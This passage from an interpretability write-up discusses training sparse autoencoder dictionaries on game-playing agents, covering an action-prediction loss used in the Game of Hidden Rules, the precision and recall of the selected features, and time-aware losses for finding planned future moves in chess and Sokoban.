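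Keeping a small component may therefore require giving it extra weight. In the two-component example, the simplified method would keep the third move only if it had about 1.13 times the weight of the pieces. When Deshpande specified a group of weak directions in artificial data, the readout error for those directions fell by 25.3%, with no sign of worse reconstruction.

Even so, a dictionary can preserve information without collecting it in a single feature. On another language model, Deshpande found that the version without labels slightly lowered the performance of probes restricted to five features. A dictionary trained this way might retain information about the third move but have no feature that matches it well.

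Another option is to train the dictionary to predict the network's actions. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this in the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sorts objects into four buckets and has to infer from accepted and rejected moves which of two rules applies. Each rule assigns a bucket to every shape. The dictionary's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{h}_t - h_t \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z_t \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert G(z_t) - \ell_t \rVert_2^2$$

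Here $h_t$ is the activation vector at decision $t$, $\hat{h}_t$ its reconstruction and $z_t$ the feature activities. The last term, which had weight $\alpha = 0.1$, trains a linear map $G$ to predict $\ell_t$, the agent's scores for its possible actions, from the features.

Tan and colleagues then selected features that were right in at least 80% of their firings. At least one selected feature fired in every relevant decision for the chosen bucket, and in 78.5% of relevant decisions for the chosen shape. But the features made different mistakes, so when any selected bucket feature was active, the label was right only 51.3% of the time. Attempts to reconstruct future moves from groups of features could have the same problem, because combining features can raise recall but lower precision.

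All these labels describe the agent's current choice, so in chess the same loss would mainly encourage features for the next move. Tan and colleagues also don't report results for a dictionary trained without the extra loss term, so the term's contribution is unknown.

Researchers could target later moves by replacing $\ell_t$ with the third move of the principal variation, but this would make the method partly supervised. A third-move feature in such a dictionary would be easier to study than a probe, but it would not be an independent discovery, because the researchers supplied the label. Training with the first move and testing on the third would preserve more independence. Researchers could also train a dictionary on a copy of the network with random weights to see how much the added loss achieves by itself.

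Dictionaries trained across time steps could avoid the need for move labels. Deshpande mentions Temporal SAE (Bhalla and colleagues, 2026), a dictionary of this kind for language models, which adds a contrastive term for neighboring tokens. Poupart's contrastive loss also uses more than one time step, but it gives the encoder a later position.

For Sokoban, a time-aware loss could reward features that stay similar from one step to the next. A planned box route often lasts for many steps, while the agent's next move changes frequently, so the loss might favor features for later moves over features for the immediate one. But features for walls and targets would satisfy the loss even better, because walls and targets never move. Unlike Poupart's encoder, this one would also have to use only the activations available at the current step.
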